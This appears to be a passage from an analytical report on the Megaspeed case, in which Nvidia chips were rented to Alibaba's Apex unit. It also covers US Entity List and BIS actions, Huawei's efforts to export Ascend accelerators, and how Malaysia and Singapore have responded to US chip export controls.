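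### The deposits and orders in Megaspeed's records

Reuters reviewed Megaspeed's internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which list agreements worth about $13.3 billion. Many of the largest agreements involve Apex, according to the Reuters breakdown in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

In late 2024, the two companies recorded monthly agreements for computing services, each worth roughly $14 million to $16 million. At $3 per chip per hour, roughly the rate implied by Datasection's Osaka contract, $15 million would rent about 6,800 chips around the clock for a month.

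The sums grew in March 2025, when two entries recorded refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement that runs through March 2028. The main Reuters story calls the second entry an order instead of a deposit. AsiaOne published that story as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), with the total in Singapore dollars.

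Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per system, close to the full price of the hardware. In July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 modules with GB300 Blackwell chips at $804 million, plus $136 million for components, or about $3.8 million per module in total. If Apex paid the deposits as recorded, it covered most of the cost of the machines it planned to rent.

The price also suggests that each module is a rack of 72 chips. If so, 615 modules would hold about 44,000 chips, more than the 36,000 that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance. But the records are contract approvals, and Reuters could not establish which deals the companies carried out.

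### Why the sums must not be added

Press reports about the case contain several totals in the billions, and each measures something different.

| Sum | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about $474 million | Apex's advance to Megaspeed in June 2024 | Singapore corporate records, reported by Bloomberg |
| $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion | Refundable deposits from Apex in March 2025 | Megaspeed's internal records, reported by Reuters |
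| About $4.2 billion | Apex's advances to Megaspeed and other companies for computing in Southeast Asia | Reuters report |
| $4.6 billion | Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia hardware | Bloomberg estimate |
| About $13.3 billion | All 110 entries in Megaspeed's records | Internal records, reported by Reuters |

If Megaspeed used Apex's advances to buy servers, adding those advances to Megaspeed's hardware purchases would count the same money twice.

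The $13.3 billion contains the same kind of double counting. Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 servers with H200 chips for $547 million, and a separate $445 million agreement with Apex involves 2,248 computing modules. These are very probably the same machines, counted once when Megaspeed buys them and again when it rents them out.

A $1.1 billion supplementary agreement listed among Apex's deals seems to cover the 249 modules that Speedmatrix ordered in July 2025. The agreement adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a quadrillion operations per second). Nvidia's specifications imply that a GB300 rack provides 180 petaflops of dense 16-bit arithmetic, so 249 racks would provide exactly 44,820.

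The two deposits of March 2025 may overlap as well. Both come from amendments to the same agreement, at almost the same price per system, so the larger could have replaced the smaller. If Apex had paid both on top of its 2024 advance, Megaspeed would have received about $4.1 billion, and almost nothing of the $4.2 billion would have been left for the other companies that Apex reportedly paid.

The total also includes loans, a $50 million deposit refund, and about $300 million of cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, so Megaspeed's actual business was smaller than the total.

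### The US investigation

The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

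The two departments gave these dates in a joint statement, which the Department of Justice (2026) published on November 17. They did not describe the suspicious activity or what the agents found during the inspection.

Megaspeed recorded the order for 249 GB300 modules in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to it, and the matching agreement with Apex called for delivery by the end of February 2026. Reuters lists the order among Speedmatrix's purchases linked to Aivres, the California server maker that was also due to supply ByteDance's cluster at Aolani. A company cut off by a chip designer can still get the designer's chips through a server maker, at least until the designer asks who the server maker's customers are.

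Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. According to AsiaOne, Nvidia told Reuters that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to the company.

Press accounts differ on what happened to the investigation after the inspection. The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department halted its inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened (Stanciuc, 2026, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*). The Taiwanese news site Newtalk writes that the lawyer, Tim Teter, reportedly contacted investigators in August 2025 (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). But EconoTimes attributes the pause to the Justice Department (2026, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*).

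Both accounts could be true, since Commerce might well have stepped back once prosecutors took over, regardless of what Nvidia's lawyer wanted. The departments promised in their joint statement to address inaccurate reporting but did not mention the lawyer or a pause. Democrats in Congress are investigating whether Nvidia's contacts influenced the case, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026).

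Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after press reports of a relationship with Alice Huang and of her alleged role in smuggling, which Reuters could not verify. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Megaspeed said Alice Huang had left the company in August 2025.

### The Entity List action

BIS added seven companies to the list on November 23, 2026:

- Apex, Megaspeed International and Swiftdata in Singapore;
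- Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS lists under Malaysia;
- Megaspeed's Thai company.

"PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company, and Malaysia's trade ministry counts only two of the seven blacklisted firms as Malaysian (Faisal, 2026, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*).

BIS cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diverting advanced computing equipment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). The committee that decides on additions to the Entity List consists of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. It does not have to prove that a company has diverted anything, and BIS did not claim to have done so here.

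CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that BIS had made no additions to the list since October 2025. The Financial Times reported that Commerce had delayed listing Megaspeed. Given the wider pause, that delay may have had less to do with Megaspeed or Nvidia than with a general reluctance to list companies during the trade truce with China.

The listing changed Megaspeed's position more than Apex's. Apex already needed a license for advanced chips because of its parent, and now it also needs one for ordinary servers and anything else subject to the EAR. Megaspeed had bought chips as a Singapore company and now needs a license to do so. IANS's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the listing is not a conviction and does not ban all business with the companies. The listing also does not require anyone to switch off installed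 servers, although Malaysia has advised its data centers to stop serving the seven companies.

Some of Megaspeed's other subsidiaries may not be on the blacklist. Its 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five foreign markets, but only four of the blacklisted companies are Megaspeed subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule could cover the others, but it is still suspended. Even if it were in force, it would not cover Alibaba, because Alibaba is Apex's owner, not its subsidiary.

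Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous" and said that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions." It promised to pursue all legal avenues. Bloomberg reported that this may be the first time the US government has put an Alibaba unit on the list, and that the specific findings against Apex were unclear. Megaspeed has said that it complies with all applicable laws, including US export controls.

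### Whether Alibaba rented the chips lawfully

The evidence that Alibaba was renting is fairly good. Corporate records show a service agreement, Megaspeed's internal records include monthly agreements for computing services, and the person close to Alibaba described the arrangement as a rental. The press has also reported that chips at a site in Johor were for Alibaba's use. Such rentals generally did not themselves need a license until the November 2026 rule. BIS described that rule's restrictions as new.

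The size of the deposits complicates the case, because a customer that pays nearly the full price of a machine in advance and holds a claim on equipment somewhat resembles its buyer. Apex could not have bought the chips without a license. In May 2026, Culper Research, the investment firm betting against Nvidia's shares, alleged that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to finance Megaspeed's purchases. The deposits that Reuters later found make this allegation more plausible.

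But Speedmatrix ordered the servers in its own name, the deposits were refundable, and no public record shows Apex taking delivery. On those facts, the arrangement was probably lawful, because financing a purchase is different from making it. BIS could argue that Megaspeed bought particular machines on Apex's behalf, but it has not done so publicly.

Swiftdata is a Singapore company, but if it had a Chinese parent, Megaspeed would have needed licenses for its own chip purchases, regardless of who rented the chips. US rules also forbid anyone to finance a shipment they know will violate export controls, so Apex could be liable for any diversion it knew about. Reuters could not establish whether the companies needed or obtained any US licenses.

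### Whether chips went to China

Proof that Megaspeed smuggled servers to China would not by itself implicate Alibaba, which could still have rented from Megaspeed lawfully. Megaspeed could have kept Apex's servers running in Malaysia while sending other servers to China, so proof of the rental does not clear Megaspeed of smuggling.

Megaspeed's records contain some evidence that it meant to keep many of its chips in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 it agreed to lease 96 megawatts of data center capacity from the Malaysian company YTL for seven years, for $897 million. A Blackwell rack draws roughly 130 kilowatts, so this capacity could power around 700 racks, not counting cooling. That is enough for all 615 racks covered by the larger Apex deposit. A company planning to ship everything to China would have little need for so much space. But The Straits Times notes that Reuters could not identify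 all the final users, and the leases do not show that Megaspeed filled the space.

The records also include 166 units of the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed for China. Their presence is weak evidence of diversion, because BIS restricted the H800 in October 2023 and anyone with leftover stock then had to sell it outside China.

The most direct evidence is a Bloomberg report of November 27, 2026, that a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang had Blackwell equipment, including a GB300 rack (The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). A Shanghai company, Shuoyao, had pledged the rack for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), and the rack's serial number appeared in a filing to Chinese regulators. A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late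 2025. These details appear in Сизов's Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg report, *Технологія Nvidia Blackwell, що використовується на китайському майданчику, пов'язана з Еліс Хуан* (2026).

Bloomberg traced the serial number of the rack used as collateral to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Borrowers can lie about collateral, but a serial number is easy to check, so the rack is good evidence that restricted chips reached China. It also undercuts Jensen Huang's past argument that such systems, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms per full rack, are too big to smuggle.

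The rack's route from Gigabyte to Shanghai is still unknown. The largest orders in Megaspeed's records involve Aivres, and Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation," according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said that the chips Megaspeed bought went to other countries without entering Singapore, and that officials were still trying to identify the end users. Investigators could settle much of this by comparing the serial numbers of the servers Megaspeed bought with those of the servers now in its data centers. No public evidence connects the Shanghai equipment to Apex.

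## Huawei Cloud and Chinese-made chips in overseas data centers

Alibaba used Megaspeed to get computing from Nvidia chips that it could not buy for its own data centers. Huawei, which the US put on the Entity List in 2019, now relies instead on its own Ascend accelerators for its AI business abroad. It has been trying to sell these chips to foreign buyers since 2025, but as of August 2026 nobody had confirmed an export, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026).

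### What the Entity List means for Huawei's cloud

The headquarters test stops Alibaba and Tencent from buying the fastest accelerators, but they can still buy most ordinary servers, such as the Intel machines that Alibaba announced for its foreign markets. Huawei's suppliers, however, need a license even for an ordinary Intel processor, wherever they deliver it. Because of the footnote on Huawei's Entity List entry, a Saudi partner that ordered Nvidia servers for Huawei's use would also need a license.

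In theory, Huawei could have rented Nvidia computing power from a neocloud before November 2026, because BIS treated remote computing as a service. But the neocloud would have risked being added to the Entity List itself, and no such rental is publicly known.

US controls also make it harder for Huawei to produce substitutes for restricted chips. They keep it from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*. Huawei has responded by designing most of its CloudMatrix 384 computing system itself. The system combines 384 Ascend accelerators with 192 of Huawei's own Kunpeng processors, according to Gizmochina (2025).

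### The May 2025 warning about Ascend chips

On May 13, 2025, BIS issued a warning about Ascend chips, *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025). The warning relies on a rule that forbids anyone to buy, use, finance or service a US-controlled item while knowing of an export violation connected with it. The rule is somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods, because a buyer can break it even if someone else committed the original offense.

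BIS reasoned as follows:

1. Fast accelerators designed by Chinese companies probably fall under the foreign direct product rule, wherever the factory is.
2. The companies involved therefore probably needed a license to send the design to the factory and another to send the finished chips back. They also needed one if certain Entity List companies, such as Huawei, took part.
3. Unless BIS granted those licenses, someone probably broke the rules in making the chip.
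4. Anyone who knows this and uses the chip may be breaking the rules as well.

The last step depends on what the buyer knows, and awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. BIS wrote that there was "a high probability" that the chips' production had required a license. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, describes this statement as notice to all companies in the US and abroad.

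BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. Its theory has some factual support for the 910C. The research organization Epoch AI cites a teardown of that chip that found processor silicon from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. For Huawei chips manufactured in China, the theory depends more on the American equipment in Chinese factories, which a foreign buyer can't easily check.

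The guidance covers any Chinese-designed chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds, so it also covers the newer Ascend 950. Epoch AI puts the 950's speed at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800.

The Commerce Department changed its public description of the guidance within days. It had first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Its revised statement referred only to "the risks of using PRC advanced computing ICs", The Japan Times reported. China accused Washington of undermining their recent trade talks in Geneva. China's Commerce Ministry argued that the new wording did not change the substance of the restrictions, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

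The ministry was mostly right. The revised wording allows that a particular chip may have been properly licensed, but a buyer would struggle to show that. BIS told buyers to confirm with their suppliers that BIS had authorized both the transfer of the design and the return of the finished chips. Huawei is unlikely to have those authorizations for the chips on the list. BIS promised not to act against companies that obtain a chip only to test its technical capabilities.

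Lawyers read the guidance as close to a ban. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* concludes that it amounts to a prohibition for both Americans and foreigners, and that none of the usual license exceptions apply. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says it effectively requires a license for any use.

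Penalties can include fines, prison and the loss of export privileges. A Malaysian data center operator with no business in the US may not worry much about an American court, but it would worry about losing its supply of Nvidia chips. Huawei has less to lose because it is already on the Entity List.

BIS did not explain whether renting time on an Ascend chip counts as using it. A Brazilian company that rents computing power from Huawei Cloud could argue that renting is not use, because BIS has long considered computing a service, but that argument is untested.

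### Malaysia's 2025 announcement and retraction

Six days after the guidance, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, launched an AI project that she said would use Huawei's chips. In a speech reported by Taipei Times (2025), she said Malaysia would be the first country to run Ascend servers "at national scale" and would deploy 3,000 units by 2026. It is unclear whether "units" meant chips or whole servers.

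The system at the launch was far smaller. Teo said a cloud run by the Malaysian company Skyvast was using eight Ascend chips and hosting a DeepSeek model, according to Developing Telecoms.

The next day David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded that "the full Chinese stack is here", as Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia downplays Huawei deal as US aims to curb China AI power* (2025) reports. Sacks meant that China was now exporting both the chips and the models that run on them. He also cited the speech as a reason for repealing the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Fortune (2025).

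Teo's office then retracted her remarks about Huawei without giving a reason. A Huawei spokesman said the company had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and the government had bought none (Malay Mail, 2025). Malaysia's trade ministry said the project, which involved Skyvast and Huawei, was not a government initiative (Kamil, 2025).

These denials don't rule out the possibility that Skyvast used the eight chips. Huawei could have lent them to Skyvast, or Skyvast could have used chips in another country over a network. Even if the chips were in Malaysia, all eight would fit in a single server. The timing suggests that Malaysia retracted the remarks because of American pressure, though no official has said so.

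In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was again leaning toward Huawei, this time for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data (carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). State-linked Telekom Malaysia manages the project, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*.

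Malaysia was considering the 910C, one of the three chips BIS had named. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that the country had signed nothing and that the number of chips was unclear. Stan adds that no government had yet openly defied the US guidance.

### Offers in the Gulf, Latin America and Egypt

In 2025 Huawei offered a couple of thousand chips to buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough of its best, the 910C. It did not complete any sales. Some Gulf buyers have since promised the US government that they will avoid Huawei equipment.

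Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018, but many concern surveillance and smart cities. According to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026), the largest with a public value is a $206 million joint venture that the AI company SenseTime announced in 2022. Huawei's 2020 Saudi agreement was for software that reads Arabic text and recognizes speech, and none of these projects requires a large cluster of accelerators.

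Huawei Cloud promotes its Riyadh region as a center for AI development, for example in a press release carried by Zawya (2025). It has also launched what it calls "agentic infrastructure" for Thai customers, according to AAP's *Huawei Cloud Launches Agentic Infrastructure and CodeArts Agent OBT in Thailand*. Customers in both countries can evidently buy AI services from Huawei, but those services could run on chips in other countries.

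In June 2026, Huawei was still studying whether to use its Ascend chips in Latin America, where it has more cloud regions than Alibaba or Tencent. Mark Chen, who runs Huawei Cloud there, confirmed that the company might use the Ascend 950 in its regional services but gave no timeline. He described the chip as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, according to Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

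The most detailed offer was to Egypt's government. In August 2026, Huawei bid to supply 1,408 Ascend 950-series chips for training AI models and 600 more chips for two clusters to run the models, with the work to be finished in 12 months. The 600 could be from the 950 series or older 910Bs. If all 2,008 were from the 950 series, they would do about as much 4-bit computing as 300 Nvidia B300s, which fit in about four racks.

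The US State Department tried to organize a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft before China's president, Xi Jinping, visited Cairo on September 1. Soon after Xi left, Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center that would use Nvidia technology. This appears to be the commercial venture by Vodafone Business, Cassava Technologies and Elsewedy Electric that Tanner describes in *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt*. If so, it does not settle the government's own tender, which Huawei could still win.

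| Place and date | Chips | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Southeast Asia, 2025 | About 2,000 of an older model | Offered, no sale completed |
| Malaysia, May 2025 | 3,000 units planned, eight chips said to be in use | Retracted; Huawei denied any sale |
| Latin America, June 2026 | Ascend 950 | Under study |
| Egypt, August 2026 | 2,008, mostly Ascend 950 series | Bid submitted |
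| Malaysia, September 2026 | Ascend 910C, number unknown | Under evaluation |

### Selling computing from China

Huawei can also serve foreign customers from data centers in China, without exporting any chips. In April 2025 it launched a CloudMatrix site in Wuhu, China, designed partly for customers abroad. In November 2026 Huawei and several other Chinese companies opened a cluster of Ascend 950DTs for foreign customers in a coastal city in southern China. The cluster cost 1 billion yuan (about $150 million), according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 per chip, it probably has fewer than 7,500 chips.

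On November 30 Huawei Cloud began selling an Ascend 950 cluster service to overseas customers, two months after its launch in China. Huawei says the platform can keep a training job running for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) does not give the location of the chips. Many of them may well be in southern China, given the new cluster there.

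This lets Huawei give the chips to Chinese customers if foreign demand is weak, and spares foreign customers from importing hardware that BIS has warned about. But it does not suit a government that wants to keep its data at home, which was the purpose of Malaysia's project.

### Other Chinese accelerators

Alibaba and Tencent have also been developing their own hardware, which ABI Research's *International Expansion a Key Focus for Chinese Cloud Providers* attributes partly to the trade war. No public evidence shows that Alibaba has installed its Zhenwu accelerators in any of its foreign regions, or that Tencent or ByteDance has installed Chinese accelerators abroad.

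Alibaba has good reasons to keep its Zhenwu chips in China. The BIS guidance covers fast accelerators from any Chinese designer, so a Zhenwu cluster in Johor could raise the same legal questions as an Ascend cluster. Alibaba also still depends on American suppliers, and on landlords and neoclouds that buy from those suppliers. Patrick reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have both bought Ascend 950s since Huawei began selling them in March 2026. Both companies have plenty of uses for those chips in China.

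### How an Ascend system compares with Nvidia's

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 contains 384 Ascend 910Cs in 16 racks, while Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 has 72 B300s in one rack. The table compares the two systems, and its last two rows compare the companies' estimated production of all AI chips in 2026. The petaflop figures are for 16-bit numbers.

| Measure | Huawei | Nvidia |
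|---|---|---|
| Computing per system | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Computing per chip | 0.8 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth per system | About 1,230 terabytes per second | About 580 terabytes per second |
| Power per H100 equivalent | About 2.1 kilowatts | About 0.7 kilowatts |
| Chips made in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of those chips | 880,000 H100 equivalents | 23 million H100 equivalents |

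Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chips can read stored data, often limits how fast a model can produce text. Huawei's system has more computing power and memory bandwidth, but it needs more than five times as many chips.

The power figure for Huawei comes from a data center in Inner Mongolia that uses 910Bs and 910Cs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the center uses 170 megawatts to provide as much computing as 81,000 H100s. The Nvidia figure assumes 130 kilowatts per rack and leaves out some of a data center's other equipment, so the real difference is probably somewhat smaller. Even so, an operator with a fixed supply of electricity in Johor could do far more computing with Nvidia's chips.

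Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, is still much slower than Nvidia's B300. It performs 2 petaflops on 4-bit numbers, compared with 13.5 for the B300, and has half the memory bandwidth. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the 950DT provides about the same bandwidth per dollar but less than a third of the computing power per dollar. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Nvidia's software is also more mature, so its chips spend less time idle.

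Huawei's chip output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. US controls cut Huawei off from the latest products of the leading South Korean and American suppliers, and Chinese production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei can get enough of this memory in 2026 for about 320,000 950DT chips, including 80,000 with smuggled memory. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia.

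### Whether Huawei could replace Nvidia abroad

Nvidia has long argued that if Washington limits sales of American chips to other countries, Chinese suppliers will take those markets. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* describes this concern, and Sacks made a similar argument about Malaysia. Beijing backs a campaign led by Huawei to export Chinese AI technology.

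But Huawei can't make nearly enough chips to replace Nvidia soon. Even if it exported every Ascend chip it made in 2026, those chips would provide less computing power than Chinese companies alone already use outside China. The Institute for Progress put that use at about 1 million H100 equivalents. The whole Horinger site provides about as much computing power as the 36,000 B200s that Aolani planned to install for ByteDance in Malaysia. Huawei also can't meet demand in China, so each chip it exports is one fewer for customers there.

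The shortage will probably last for years. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in 2027 and again in 2028, but Nvidia is also improving its chips.

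The argument is more convincing for small government projects. Egypt's 1,408 chips would be less than half a percent of the year's 950DTs, so Huawei could fill dozens of such orders if Beijing considered them important. A government that builds its systems on Huawei's software might find it expensive to switch, and Huawei could sell it more chips later.

The known cases are weak evidence that US restrictions drive buyers to Huawei. Malaysia was considering Ascend chips in 2026 even though Nvidia could usually ship there without a license. It wanted control over its data, and may also have feared that the US would restrict Nvidia's sales later. In Egypt, the US responded to Huawei's bid with its own offer, and Egypt soon announced a much larger project with Nvidia's chips. This suggests that American companies can compete well when the US government allows them to sell.

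Controls aimed at Chinese companies differ from limits on whole countries. If ByteDance lost its rented Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Malaysian companies could still buy from Nvidia. ByteDance might want to install Ascend chips there instead, but it would have to compete for them with customers in China and find a data center willing to risk losing its American supplies.

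## How host governments have treated these facilities

Data centers in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Brazil must follow local law as well as US export rules. None of the main host governments bars Chinese-owned clouds, and several have offered incentives to attract them. The governments differ more over chips: whether their own law restricts AI servers, what they know about the customers, and how much they help US officials.

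In November 2026 the US announced that exporters would need a license to send the most advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. They had needed one for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia since 2023.

### Malaysia before the new US rule

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models back to China.

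Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). The ministry said that data centers "are free to make their own commercial decisions", but that circumventing export controls was illegal. It also offered to help any other government monitor trade in goods controlled by that government.

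The ministry was still checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. If the Journal's account was right, the chips stayed in Malaysia and only data and models crossed the border. US rules generally allowed this as long as the company that owned the chips had no Chinese parent, so Malaysia had little reason to intervene. When the ministry warned about circumvention, it probably meant moving the servers themselves to China, which would have been diversion.

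China's foreign ministry said it requires Chinese companies abroad to obey local law. It also objected to anyone "coercing other countries" into restricting their cooperation with China.

In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with the US in which it promised to cooperate on export controls. The agreement was not yet binding in June 2026 because it was still unratified, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026).

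The US can also pressure Malaysia through tariffs. The two countries expect their tariff talks to last into the first quarter of 2027, and Malaysia wants to keep the overall US tariff on its goods at 19% or less, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kadar tarif* (2026). Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister in charge of those talks, is also responsible for Malaysia's data center policy, so he would find it hard to defy Washington on chips while asking for lower tariffs.

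### Malaysia's response in November 2026

On November 18, two days after the US announcement, Johari asked Washington to clarify its new license requirements and how they applied to services data centers provide to third parties. He promised to notify all 117 approved data center projects once he had an official answer. He said operators that want American GPUs must comply with US rules (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

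His question about third parties matters for landlords because a company that leases a data hall to a neocloud may never buy a chip and may not know who uses the neocloud's servers.

Johari emphasized that buyers should obey US rules, whereas in 2025 the ministry had stressed data centers' freedom to make their own decisions. But he was not enforcing those rules, and a Malaysian operator that ignored him would mainly risk losing its American suppliers.

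The Malaysian government went further after BIS added Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, which promotes and approves investment, prepared a notice advising data centers not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. *Mida orders data centre operators to block seven US-blacklisted entities* (Malaysiakini, 2026) calls the notice an order, but *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes it as advice.

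Malaysia asked its data center operators to stop even leasing floor space to the companies on the US list. This goes further than the US listing, which does not ban all business with them. The request could be expensive for YTL, which had agreed to a seven-year lease with Megaspeed. The trade ministry said Malaysia would "not allow itself to be used as a channel to circumvent export controls".

The authority evidently keeps some records of who occupies Malaysian data centers. The ministry used them to establish that one of the listed companies, PT Megaspeed International, was neither an operator nor a tenant in Malaysia. Tan reports that officials had also visited data centers occupied by Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, and that the ministry described these visits as routine monitoring.

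A list of tenants would show that Speedmatrix occupied a hall in Johor, but not necessarily that Alibaba was using the servers inside. To learn that, officials would need Speedmatrix's contracts or a law requiring operators to report who their customers are.

### Anwar's distinction between American and Chinese companies

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has tried to accept some US conditions without turning away Chinese investors. In an interview published in late November, he said the chip restrictions would not change Malaysia's relations with China and that Malaysia was not siding with either the US or China. He also said he generally found Beijing easier to deal with, according to The Straits Times' *US chip curbs will not impact Malaysia’s China ties* (2026).

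On December 1, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a US condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies be exported only to the US. He would not accept a condition that barred companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He had explained this position to President Trump in Manila, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

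Anwar compared the condition to a Saudi investor in Malaysia's oil industry requiring the oil to be processed in Saudi Arabia. In his view, such terms are a matter for the companies involved, and Malaysia has "no other choice" if it wants to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. He mentioned Nvidia and Google, which has a $15 billion project in Malaysia.

Anwar's answer about where chips are made and sold did not address who may use them, which is the issue in the dispute over data centers. Aolani's servers for ByteDance contain chips made in Taiwan, so a condition on Malaysian production would not determine whether ByteDance may rent the servers. Taken literally, the condition would stop an American company's Malaysian factory from supplying a data center in Singapore. Anwar said the condition was subject to existing agreements, which may allow exceptions.

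### Singapore's position on US export controls

Singapore's government says openly that it does not enforce US chip controls. In *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs says the same of all "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". The ministry still expects companies in Singapore to take such controls into account, and it does not condone using fraud to get around them.

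Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said at a press conference in Canberra on November 24, 2026 that the country does not want to be "used and abused as a conduit" and was working with US officials on a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement". Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the prime minister called this a complex task because Singapore does not have full information on where the chips end up.

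Much of Nvidia's business in Singapore consists of orders and payments for chips that go elsewhere. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue from chip sales but only 1% of the chips in use, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). A company's Singapore office can order and pay for servers that the seller delivers directly to Malaysia. Singapore then has the company's records, but its customs officers may never see the servers.

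The 22% figure is therefore a poor measure of both Singapore's own computing capacity and smuggling. Multinational companies have many lawful reasons to pay through Singapore, but doing so also lets a dishonest buyer use a Singapore address to make an order for another country look legitimate.

Singapore's prime minister expected the new US rule to reduce this trade somewhat, but thought the country could manage the effect. He was more worried about chips for companies and data centers in Singapore. A minister told parliament in 2025 that these chips mainly serve major enterprises and the government, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

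On November 17, the day after the US announcement, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. They agreed to work on practical arrangements for what the two governments call "trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore thus offered to help with US checks while asking for a dependable supply of chips.

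### The server fraud cases

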